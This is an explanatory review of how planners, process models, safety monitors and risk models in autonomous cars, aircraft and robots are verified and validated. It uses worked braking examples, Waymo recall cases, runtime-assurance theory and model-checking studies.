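# Verification and validation of planning and decision models in safety-critical autonomous systems

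## What are process, safety and risk models, and what does it mean to check them?

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots choose their own actions using a planner, which compares the available actions, often several times a second, and picks one. To predict where each action would lead, the planner uses a process model, which describes how the machine and its surroundings behave and respond to actions. Engineers usually tune the planner and its process model for performance, which may mean short journeys, a smooth ride or high output. Many designs add a safety model, which separates acceptable states and actions from unacceptable ones, and a risk model, which describes how hazardous events arise, how likely they are and how much harm they do. Engineers check these models through verification and validation. Verification tests whether a model, plan or program meets its stated requirements.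 Validation tests whether a model or requirement fits the real world and its intended use.

Every such machine has a process model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, start with the simplest case, a controller whose model is a set of differential equations. Engineers use the equations at design time, and the finished product contains only the control laws derived from them. A self-driving car has to build most of its model while it drives. Its perception system uses machine learning to interpret camera and lidar (laser ranging) data and build a model of the road layout, other road users and obstructions. A separate action system then uses that model to calculate driving decisions.

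### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Another car, travelling at 25 metres per second, moves into its lane 25 metres ahead.

The process model predicts what follows from each possible response. If neither car changes speed, they collide after five seconds. If the automated car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and the other driver holds a steady speed, the closing speed falls to zero after 2.5 seconds. The gap shrinks by 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 metres, to a minimum of 18.75 metres. A planner tuned for comfort and journey time will choose a response like this. The prediction assumes that the other driver will not brake.

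The safety model forbids certain states regardless of the forecast. A very simple one might require a gap of at least the distance the car travels in one second, which is 30 metres at this speed. Under that rule, the cut-in puts the automated car in a forbidden state through no action of its own, so a usable rule must also cover recovery by requiring the car to brake until the one-second gap is restored.

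The risk model describes how the scene could lead to harm. Suppose the other driver sees a queue and brakes at 6 m/s² just after moving in. If the automated car keeps braking gently, the gap closes according to 5t + ½(6 − 2)t² = 25, which gives a collision after 2.5 seconds at a closing speed of 15 m/s. Even if the planner switches to full braking at 8 m/s² after one second, the car needs about a metre more space than it has. Braking hard from the outset would avoid this collision but make it more likely that a following vehicle runs into the back. The risk model has to supply a likelihood and a severity for each of these events. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, separates the two quantities with a similar traffic example. The likelihood is the probability that a near-collision leads to a collision. The severity depends on the consequences of the collision, which differ according to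 whether the other vehicle was leading, following or oncoming.

The most likely outcome of a cut-in is that nothing happens, and a process model can predict that accurately while missing the case that matters. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a left turn across traffic, where a pedestrian is unlikely to be hidden behind an obstruction, but the possibility may determine whether accelerating is defensible. They also object to reducing risk to a single number that combines probability and severity. Two cut-ins could have the same score even though one car has an empty lane to swerve into and the other is between a guardrail and a lorry.

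### The process model and the risk model drawn from it

Gleirscher gives the relation between the models a more exact form. The "process" is the operation of a robot in its physical environment, and the process model, P, consists of states, actions and outcomes. One action may lead to several successor states, each with a probability. A common way of writing such a model down is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and for each state *s* and action *a* the probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that the next state is *s′*. For planning, engineers add a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and the planner looks for the actions that achieve the best long-run value,

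$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a driver who has been weaving for the last minute is more likely to brake suddenly, the weaving has to be part of the state, or the model will miss it.

The risk model abstracts from P. It discards most of the detail and keeps a set of risk factors, each of which sorts the states of P into a safe region, a risky region and a region with no label. It also keeps only those events that matter for risk: endangerments, which lead into the risky region, and mitigations, which lead out of it. With "gap too short" as the risk factor, thousands of combinations of speed and position collapse into a few regions. The cut-in is an endangerment, and braking until the gap reopens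 is a mitigation. (Gleirscher goes on to develop an algebra for combining many such factors.)

It is easy to overlook states that no analyst has classified as safe or dangerous. A car straddling the lane marking, perhaps moving in and perhaps only drifting, may be in such a state. Gleirscher describes a permissive and a restrictive way to analyse these states. A permissive analysis identifies dangerous states step by step and removes them from the safe set. A restrictive analysis starts from a point where every state may count as unsafe, then expands the safe set. Gleirscher chooses the permissive analysis because the restrictive one can rule out too much, but a permissive analysis can treat a dangerous state as safe if the analyst has missed it.

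Gleirscher's risk model also serves partly as a safety model, since its labels draw a boundary between safe and risky. The two functions are worth distinguishing even when one piece of software performs both, because the boundary can be correct while the probabilities attached to it are wrong, or vice versa.

### Verified and still wrong

The usual way to distinguish verification from validation comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. In *What Good are Models?* (2018), Lee and Sirjani phrase it as two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Their example is a driverless hauler in a quarry. The customer wants it to avoid unexpected obstacles without bringing the whole site to a standstill. An engineer turns this into a logical formula that requires the hauler to halt temporarily when it senses an obstacle.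 Validation checks that the formula captures what the customer wanted, and verification checks that the control program satisfies the formula.

Formal verification compares one model with another, so it can produce a proof. Simulation and model checking both examine only the model. Each simulation run shows one possible behaviour for one set of inputs, while model checking automatically covers every behaviour the model allows for a family of inputs.

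Suppose the requirement is that fewer than one cut-in in 10,000 ends in contact. In the Markov decision process, the action "brake gently" almost always leads to a steady gap, but once in 20,000 times the other driver suddenly brakes hard and the cars collide. A model checker works through the possibilities and confirms that the planner meets the requirement, with a collision rate half the limit. The proof is correct, but if drivers who cut in on a busy stretch before an exit brake that hard once in 2,000 times, the same planner causes contact there five times as often as the requirement permits. Repeating the verification would not help, because the transition probabilities are among its inputs. The problem is worse if the model has no hard-braking branch at all. As Ma and colleagues observe, better calibration, which means adjusting predicted probabilities until they match observed frequencies,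 cannot recover a hazard that the model leaves out.

To find the error, engineers must compare the model's output with ground truth, meaning measured or recorded facts. Here that would be the positions and speeds of real cars after real cut-ins. Because all measurement carries error, engineers can only approximately assure that a model is faithful to the world. Lee and Sirjani consider the best available validation to be an experiment that could have exposed a mismatch but did not.

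The measurements should also come from a source other than the system under test. Rushby (2022), in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception*, recommends that a vehicle continually validate its model by predicting its next sensor reports and checking the errors, but notes that this could fail if the perception system cannot detect red cars. The model would then contain no red cars, and its predictions would match the sensor reports even as the vehicle headed for a collision with one. The vehicle may get some warning if another car, which the system can see, pulls in ahead of the red one. The red car then blocks the view of that car, and because the model still predicts a car there, its disappearance produces a large prediction error.

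### Descriptive and prescriptive models

Rushby borrows a distinction from the engineer Edward Lee that explains why the models need different checks. A descriptive model, the usual kind in science, represents how the world is, while a prescriptive model, the usual kind in engineering, specifies how something should be. If a descriptive model doesn't match the world, the model is wrong, but if a machine doesn't match its prescriptive model, the machine is wrong. In Rushby's safety argument, engineers show that the actual system matches its prescriptive model, which is verification. They then combine that model with a descriptive model of the world and check whether the combination is safe.

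In the cut-in, the process model's account of other drivers is descriptive, as is the estimate of how often they brake hard, so traffic data can correct both. The limit of one contact in 10,000 is prescriptive. It is a decision about how much risk people will accept, so traffic data cannot show that it is the right limit.

A safety model combines prescriptions with facts about the world. The one-second rule, for example, prescribes a gap between cars but also relies on facts about how they brake. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 25 metres apart. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower reacts within one second and brakes equally hard, the follower uses up the whole gap and stops at the leader's bumper. If a heavy load or worn tyres limit the follower to 4 m/s², it needs another 26 metres. The follower may have obeyed the rule in both cases. Verification can establish that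 it did, but the braking figure has to come from measurements of real vehicles. Engineers cannot remove every doubt by lengthening the gap, because the car would then brake for harmless cut-ins, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an unnecessary emergency stop may itself cause a rear-end collision.

Assumptions like the braking figure hold only under some conditions, so safety claims come with an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system's makers designed it to operate. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, lists restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and on the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives the example of a motorway system limited to a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. A braking figure from dry tarmac may be valid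 in that domain but useless in rain. Strong evidence is easier to get for a narrow domain. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is feasible to provide strong assurance for automatic emergency braking within a domain as small as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

### Four ways to fail

A fault in any of the models, or in the software and hardware that run them, can cause a dangerous action. A check that exposes one fault may miss another.

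| Failure | In the cut-in | What can expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong process model | The model has the other driver holding speed; the driver brakes | Comparing predictions with recorded traffic |
| Wrong safety boundary | One second is too short a gap for a heavily loaded car | Measuring braking and reaction times; studying crashes in which the car obeyed the rule |
| Wrong risk number | The model rates an impact at 15 m/s as minor damage | Comparing estimates with injury and damage records |
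| Implementation that departs from its model | The design has the car check the gap every 0.1 seconds; on an overloaded processor it takes 0.6 | Verifying the program and hardware against the design |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which the robotaxi company filed with the US road-safety regulator, gives a real example of a wrong process model. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup did not follow directly behind the truck and stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's software may have mispredicted where a vehicle in that position would go. One Waymo car struck the pickup, and another struck it several minutes later. Neither collision injured anyone.

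The flood case in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) looks more like a wrong safety boundary, though the report gives no cause. In April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and drove into an impassable section. Since the car had detected the water, the fault seems to have been in the boundary between water that calls for caution and water that calls for a stop. Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flood risk was elevated. This narrowed the operational design domain but left the boundary unchanged.

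In May 2024, a wrong risk score contributed to a Waymo car's collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system could assign such a pole a "low damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting it. A low score could lead to a collision only if the pole also stood in the car's intended path, inside the road boundary, with no hard road edge on the map and no other object nearby that the car would avoid. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

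Other failures are hard to assign to a single type of model. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles that could start moving again beside a school bus while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A long-standing feature kept the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. Then a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and move the car. Police issued 12 citations, and no collisions resulted. A change to the process model had led the cars to break a traffic rule that had not changed. The remedy gave staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of its way.

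## Why keep safety models apart from the model a planner optimises, and when does the separation hold?

In Waymo's school-bus recall, a change to the cars' predictions led them to break a traffic rule that nobody had changed. One way to prevent such side effects is to keep the safety rule in a separate runtime monitor, which checks each action the planner proposes and can block it. When the monitor blocks an action, a simpler fallback behaviour takes over, such as braking to a stop.

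### The case for separation

If the process model underestimates the danger of an action, the planner gives that action too good a score and is more likely to pick it. The more options the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose danger the model has badly underestimated.

Even with a large penalty for collisions, a planner can choose an unsafe action if its process model underestimates the chance of a collision. Suppose a car can save five seconds by squeezing past a parked lorry, and the planner counts a collision as 1,000 seconds of delay. If the true chance of a collision is 2%, the expected penalty is 20 seconds and the car should wait. If the process model puts the chance at 0.2%, the expected penalty falls to two seconds and the car goes. Raising the collision penalty to 10,000 seconds would make the car wait, but a model that put the chance at 0.04% would still send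 it through. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that no finite penalty stops a sufficiently miscalibrated model from ranking an unsafe action first. In the paper's robot controller, a learned model ranks the actions, and a separate set of checks with no learned parameters decides which of them the robot may take.

A small monitor is also easier to verify than a large planner. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the monitor can ignore the planner's performance goals, so verifying it gets no harder as the planner grows more complex. Engineers can retrain or replace the planner without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the planner itself, and regard the monitor as an addition to that confidence.

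Another argument for separation is that a monitor enforcing a few essential properties, such as "always able to stop in time", can cover many hazards without a separate mechanism for each. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. Traditional safety engineering would give each type its own means of detection and recovery, which they consider prohibitive in an unpredictable environment.

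### From proposed action to fallback

Most current designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s. Engineers also call the arrangement "doer/checker", and "runtime assurance" is the broader name for this family of methods. In each control cycle, a Simplex system works roughly as follows:

1. The planner proposes an action. The planner can be a neural network, an optimiser or a human operator.
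2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would produce a moment later.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, a switch passes the planner's action to the motors and brakes. Otherwise the switch passes the fallback's action.
5. Once the fallback has control, a release condition determines when the planner gets it back. Without a suitable condition, the machine may flip rapidly between the two near the boundary.

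Hobbs and colleagues' main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter jet. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft went into a dive. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot had the planner's role in the architecture, and the roll and pull-up was the fallback. Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre, and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety buffer, would meet the terrain.

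Other designs avoid the hard switch. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the planner's action that satisfies the safety constraints, and a blending design gradually shifts control to the fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare these options for machines with little computing power. A filter may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem within each control cycle, and it can produce rapid on-off corrections near the boundary. Blending gives smoother commands, but the planner's and fallback's actions can partly cancel out, which makes the combination hard to prove safe. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex because its switch needs little computation, though it depends heavily on an accurate account of when the fallback still works.

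### Safe now, but too late to stop

The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The recoverable set is the smaller set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine inside the safe set from then on. A monitor that checks only whether the machine is in the safe set will intervene too late. Hobbs and colleagues use different names, calling the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set".

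Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It takes 0.4 seconds from sensing the obstacle to applying the brakes, and then slows at 6 m/s². It travels 20 × 0.4 = 8 metres before braking starts and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, a total of 41.3 metres. At distance *d* and speed *v*, the car is in the recoverable set if

$$d \ge 0.4v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}$$

A monitor that acts when the car is 35 metres from the obstacle is too late, even though the car has hit nothing and is still in the safe set. The car would begin braking with 27 metres left and hit the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s.

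The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check. When the car is 43 metres away, the fallback could still stop it. But if the monitor checks ten times a second and the planner proposes to hold the car's speed, the car will be 41 metres away at the next check, just outside the recoverable set, so the monitor must reject the proposal now. Sifakis and Harel note that detecting such cases in time requires a close analysis of how the machine moves.

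For simple machines, engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, as in the formula above. For complex ones, this calculation may be intractable, so the monitor simulates the fallback during operation and checks that it ends in a state where the machine can safely remain. A car may stop in a suitable place, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, may fly a holding circle. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulated manoeuvres are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

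Engineers usually choose a cautious estimate of the recoverable set, which can make the monitor intervene too early. If they assume braking of 4 m/s² to allow for wet roads, the stopping distance becomes 58 metres, and on a dry road the monitor would take control almost 17 metres earlier than necessary. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating many recoverable sets at design time, each for a different range of conditions. During operation, the software assembles the set that fits the current conditions and can choose between several fallbacks. On a small wheeled robot following a path, the switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

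### When can the safety argument rest on the monitor alone?

In the simplest Simplex design, the planner proposes one action per cycle and the monitor knows the machine's true state. But modern planners often generate many candidate actions or try again after a rejection, and sensors give only a partial view. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when a safety argument still holds for any planner under these conditions.

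They begin with a common method that fails. Suppose the monitor applies a statistical test to each proposed action, and the test wrongly admits a dangerous action 5% of the time. The planner submits ten actions, all dangerous, and carries out the first that passes. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one action passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe action, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 unsafe proposals is 0.92. Ordinary retrying is enough to cause this, even if the planner isn't designed to defeat the monitor. The chance stays at 5% if the monitor is always wrong about all the actions or none of them, and is even higher than 0.92 if its errors never coincide. Any monitor that judges each proposal separately with a learned critic or a batch of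 random simulations may have this problem.

Wan and colleagues show that three conditions together are enough for a guarantee that does not depend on the planner.

The first, "setwise soundness", requires that the set of all actions the monitor would permit have only a small probability of containing an unrecoverable action. If the set contains none, the planner cannot find one, however many times it retries.

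The second is a no-bypass rule. The machine carries out the planner's action only if that action is in the permitted set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The planner must have no other route to the motors and brakes, and it must not be able to weaken the check. For example, a rule that skips the check whenever the planner reports high confidence would let an overconfident planner bypass the monitor.

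The third is a design-time certificate. Engineers must show that the machine will stay safe if every action is recoverable and the fallback takes over only after a run of sound decisions. The certificate may have a small chance of failing, but the limit on that chance must hold for every possible planner.

Under these conditions, the probability of a safety violation over *T* steps satisfies

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta$$

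where αₜ is the largest chance that the permitted set at step *t* contains an unrecoverable action, and η is the largest chance that the certificate fails. No property of the planner appears in the formula. The limit still holds if engineers replace the planner halfway through a journey, even with one built to defeat the monitor.

The first condition is also necessary for limiting the chance that an unrecoverable action is admitted. If the permitted set might contain such an action, some planner would find it, so no limit on the chance of admitting one can be lower than the chance that the set is faulty. Wan and colleagues do not claim that the condition is necessary for safety itself, because a machine may take an uncertified action and come to no harm.

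The sum in the formula can grow quickly. With ten checks a second and a one-in-a-million chance of a faulty set at each check, an hour's driving gives 36,000 checks and a limit of 3.6%. Wan and colleagues recommend using statistics only to estimate the machine's state. The software maintains a region that should contain the true state throughout the journey, and the monitor permits only actions recoverable from every state in the region. If the obstacle in the earlier example is between 40 and 46 metres away, the monitor must act as though it were at 40 and brake. The limit then becomes Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the region. Engineers have to calculate this chance for all the measured quantities together, because thirteen independent measurements, each with a 95% interval, all fall within their intervals only 51% of the time.

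A second theorem limits what any monitor can achieve when its sensors cannot tell two situations apart. Let α be the chance that the monitor permits an unrecoverable action in the dangerous situation, β the chance that it refuses a useful action in the harmless one, and δ a measure between 0 and 1 of how well the sensor data separate the two. Then

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Suppose a van hides a crossing, and the sensor data are the same whether or not a pedestrian is there, so δ is zero. If the monitor may let the car continue at full speed at most 1% of the time when a pedestrian is there, the same limit applies when the crossing is empty. With a sensor that raises δ to 0.3, the monitor can let the car continue at most 31% of the time when the crossing is empty. The car can still make progress by slowing to a speed that is safe in either case. Engineers may also be able to rule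 out the dangerous case at design time, for example on a fenced motorway. If neither is possible, the fallback has to take over.

These theorems cover a single monitor and assume that the recoverable actions are calculated correctly. If the braking figure is wrong, η is wrong too, even though the formula doesn't depend on the planner. Separation reduces what engineers must validate, but they still need evidence for the state estimate, the fallback and the model of the machine.

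### Risk as part of the planner's objective

The rival approach gives the planner responsibility for risk. The simplest version adds a penalty to the score, as with the parked lorry. A stricter version uses a chance constraint, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write in essence as

$$\min_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{safe throughout}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

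The planner chooses the policy π that minimises an objective *J*, such as journey time, among those whose risk is no greater than ε. It can no longer accept a risk above ε to save time.

A planner that accounts for risk has an advantage when it is unclear what another road user will do. Suppose a car in the next lane may cut in. A reactive design carries on until it detects the cut-in and then brakes. A monitor would let the planner continue until the last recoverable moment. A planner that accounts for risk can prepare a branching plan. It might slow slightly for the first second to leave room for the other car, then brake or resume speed once the other driver's intention is clear. This may avoid the need for an emergency response.

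Its weakness is that the probabilities come from the planner's own model. Zheng and colleagues explain that planners cannot solve the full problem exactly, so they approximate it with a limited tree of possible futures. If the tree leaves out a future, the plan contains no response to it. A planner may also treat a cut-in as certain once its estimated probability passes a threshold such as 0.95, so the safety of the response depends on how reliable that estimate is. Optimising under a chance constraint can still favour plans that exploit model errors, because a plan whose risk is underestimated can appear to meet the limit while scoring well on the planner's objective.

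Zhong and colleagues compared the two approaches and their combination on ten simulated robot tasks, with 600 attempts per design. Their "full shield" is a monitor that checks, among other things, whether the robot can still stop safely after each action.

| Design | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Planner and one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
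| Planner and full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Planner and learned risk score | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Planner, risk score and full shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Without any monitor, the risk score halved the collision rate and left the robot stuck slightly less often. The full shield prevented more collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Using the risk score and shield together gave the best results for success, collisions and stuck attempts. The improvement in success over the risk score alone could be chance, but the difference in collisions, 3% against 9%, is too large to be chance. The results support using both, with the planner avoiding danger and the monitor enforcing the limit. Zheng and colleagues also consider the approaches complementary, and suggest requiring each planned branch to end in a recoverable state.

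### Shared perception

A monitor often uses the same perception system as the planner. If that system cannot detect red cars, as in Rushby's example, the planner steers towards one while the monitor classifies the road as clear.

As a partial defence, Hobbs and colleagues describe checking the monitor's inputs for missing signals, stale data and implausible values. Auto GCAS, for example, must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Such checks can catch obvious sensor failures, but they would miss a false but plausible report of an empty road.

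Sifakis and Harel propose "relative verification", in which engineers verify the conventional parts of a system on the assumption that the machine-learning parts are correct. This makes the dependence explicit, but somebody still has to justify the assumption. In Wan and colleagues' formula, the corresponding term to justify is Γ, the chance that the true state lies outside the estimated region. The objection therefore applies to any monitor that shares the planner's perception. But a planner that handles risk on its own would also miss the red car, so the objection is no reason to prefer one.

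### Caution and the fallback rate

A monitor can prevent every collision by never letting the machine move, so a low collision rate means little by itself. Zhong and colleagues insist that developers also report fallback frequency. Their robot tries four fallbacks in order: stop, back up to the last position where a permitted action existed, search for a new plan, and call a human operator. The researchers want a separate figure for each, because a brief stop and a call for help have very different consequences. Hobbs and colleagues suggest also measuring how long the fallback stays in control, how much it changes the planner's action, and whether it intervenes only near the safety boundary.

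False interventions can undermine safety if people respond by switching the monitor off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". To decide what counted as interference, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and begin a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers then set Auto GCAS to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground, by which time an attentive pilot would already have pulled up.

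The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For lift doors, Hobbs and colleagues would accept many false alarms to keep the doors from closing on a person, since passengers can almost always take the stairs.

### When the fallback causes harm

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, which complicates the claim that planners are interchangeable. Suppose a monitor stops a car once every 1,000 km and one stop in 500 leads to a rear-end collision, giving one collision every 500,000 km. If a retrained planner triggers a stop every 100 km, the rate rises to one collision every 50,000 km, even though the monitor and the fallback are unchanged.

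Wan and colleagues' theorem avoids this result only because the design-time certificate has to hold for every planner, including one that triggers the fallback as often as possible. A certificate that covers a single stop in isolation is not enough. Unless engineers can certify the system for every planner, the safety argument depends on the fallback rate, and they have to measure that rate again each time they change the planner.

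A fallback may also keep the vehicle safe but cause its mission to fail, or a monitor may approve safe driving that makes the mission impossible to complete. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that covers the mission as well as the vehicle. In a highway simulator, they gave cars faulty commands that skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted zone or used too much of the fuel budget. Their monitor looked several steps ahead and rejected any command that would endanger the car or make the mission impossible to complete.

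In 108 simulated runs per method, a Simplex monitor that checked only the car's safety detected none of the mission faults. Its success rate was 44%, the same as with no monitor. The mission-level monitor detected faults in 59% of runs and raised the success rate to 73%, but it used the fallback 5.4 times per run on average, compared with 1.4 for the Simplex monitor. Lengthening the mission-level monitor's forecast from one step to four cut its fallback use from about 17 times per run to about five and raised its success rate from 52% to 72%. In separate runs without faults, however, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands, compared with 1% for the one-step version.

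In all 30 failures Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback took over but was not enough, and 24 of them involved a failure of vehicle safety. Tsai and Hariri mainly blame the fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, although in nine cases the monitor detected the fault late or not at all. The monitor predicted the effects of the planner's command but did not simulate the fallback from the resulting states, so it could approve a command that left the fallback unable to recover.

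## How can a planner's decisions be verified against a separate safety model?

Before a machine goes into service, engineers can look for gaps like the one in Tsai and Hariri's monitor by checking every state that the planner's decisions could produce. If the planning model is small, a computer can check each state individually. When there are too many states, or the motion is continuous, engineers prove that whole regions are safe and check the planner's choices against those regions.

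### Model checking on a small scale

Suppose an underwater vehicle has to survey two areas, A and B, in either order, and then travel to a recovery point. It starts with 10 units of energy. Travelling from its starting point to A uses 3 units, and travelling to B uses 4. Travelling between the two areas uses 2, and travelling to the recovery point uses 5 from A or 3 from B.

A model checker begins with the starting state and lists every state that one action can produce. It then does the same from each new state until it finds no more. Here it finds seven states, the start and six others, with these energy levels:

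| Order | After first area | After second area | At recovery point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B, then A | 6 | 4 | −1 |

Engineers write the requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The battery requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{energy} \ge 0)$$

where **G** means "in every state from now on". The checker finds that the state with −1 units breaks the requirement, and returns the path to it (start, B, A, recovery point) as a counterexample. An engineer might then add a guard, a condition that permits a move only if the vehicle has enough energy for it. The guard removes the offending state. The other six all satisfy the requirement, so the check now amounts to a proof, though only about this model.

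The guarded vehicle can still survey B, then A, and end up stranded with 4 units when it needs 5 to return. This satisfies the battery requirement but violates a second requirement, **F**(at recovery point), where **F** means "eventually". The battery requirement is a safety property and the recovery requirement is a liveness property, and a model can satisfy one without the other.

The same search can produce plans. If an engineer asks whether the vehicle can reach the recovery point after surveying both areas, the checker returns a path that does so: start, A, B, recovery point.

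### An underwater vehicle that plans with a model checker

Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *GRAVITAS*, built a planner of this kind for the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle. Their model rewards surveying areas and reaching the recovery point, and subtracts for energy use. The model checker searches for the plan with the highest total. They then used the same checker to test three safety properties across every plan the model allows, and it confirmed that no plan puts the vehicle where an obstacle is, drains the battery, or surfaces the vehicle within 3 units of a hostile vessel.

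The checker can be just as useful when it finds no plan. In one scenario, the vehicle has to report its results, but no friendly vessel is close enough to receive them underwater, so the vehicle must surface and use a satellite. With a hostile vessel nearby, the checker found no way to report without contact. Bride and colleagues added a task that first moves the vehicle away, and the checker then returned a plan that allowed it to report and avoid contact.

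The safety properties are separate from the planner's rewards, but both depend on the same model of the vehicle and the sea. In the published code, the guard on each move compares the battery level with the distance to the next location, but the move reduces the battery level by that distance multiplied by an energy rate. The guard therefore protects the battery only if the rate is 1 or less, which is a good reason to check the battery property itself. The obstacle property compares the coordinates of the vehicle and the obstacles at each step of the plan. A separate program, which Bride and colleagues did not verify, turns those steps into a smooth path, so their proof does not rule out a collision between steps.

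In a simulated mission, the planner's model estimated that the first survey would use 14,400 units of energy, but a strong current raised the actual figure to 23,284. The software detected the difference, raised its later estimates to 162% of their original values, and dropped one of the two remaining areas. The current then died down, and the second survey used 17,411 units, compared with the revised estimate of 27,216. The battery proof was valid for the model throughout, but only the comparison with actual consumption showed that the model no longer matched conditions in the water.

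Exhaustive checking also becomes slow as the model grows. On the vehicle's onboard computer, choosing the order of the survey areas and where to enter and leave each one took 0.14 seconds for two areas, 3.2 seconds for three, 40 seconds for four and 291 seconds for five. At its cruising speed of 5.4 km/h, the vehicle would travel about 436 metres before the five-area plan was ready.

Bride and colleagues suggest a way to use a faster, unverified planner. The planner proposes a complete plan, and the model checker runs only that plan through the verified model, which takes much less time than searching every possible plan. If the plan fails, the software rules it out and the planner tries again. An accepted plan has the same safety guarantee as one produced by the model checker, although it may not be the best plan available.

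### Model checking while a robot drives

In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) made model checking fast enough to use during operation by keeping the model very small. When their wheeled robot detects an obstacle, it takes a laser scan of its immediate surroundings. The software then considers a few short sequences of driving straight and turning 90 degrees left or right.

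To get a plan, the software gives the checker a deliberately pessimistic requirement:

$$\neg\,(\text{safe} \;\mathbf{U}\; (\text{safe} \wedge \text{horizon}))$$

**U** means "until", and "horizon" describes a state from which the robot can drive straight on with no known obstacle ahead. The requirement is that no sequence keeps the robot safe until it reaches such a state. If the requirement is false, the counterexample is a safe sequence, and the robot follows it.

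Planning took 10.1 milliseconds on average and 18.76 at worst on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, well within the researchers' 100-millisecond deadline. An earlier version that used a general-purpose model checker took about three seconds. The check itself took only about 20 milliseconds of that, and the rest was spent compiling the model and passing messages between programs.

Chandler and colleagues compared the robot with one that could plan only a single step ahead. Each robot made 45 runs from inside a cul-de-sac. The model-checking robot had no collisions and the simpler robot had three, a difference small enough to be chance. The simpler robot also took longer paths out. In two longer trials in an enclosure, the simpler robot got stuck in the cul-de-sac for more than a minute each time and collided at least six times across both trials, while the model-checking robot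 neither collided nor got stuck. The method assumes that nothing else moves, so the model would not include a person who walked into the robot's path after the snapshot. It also assumes that errors in sensing and steering stay within known limits.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

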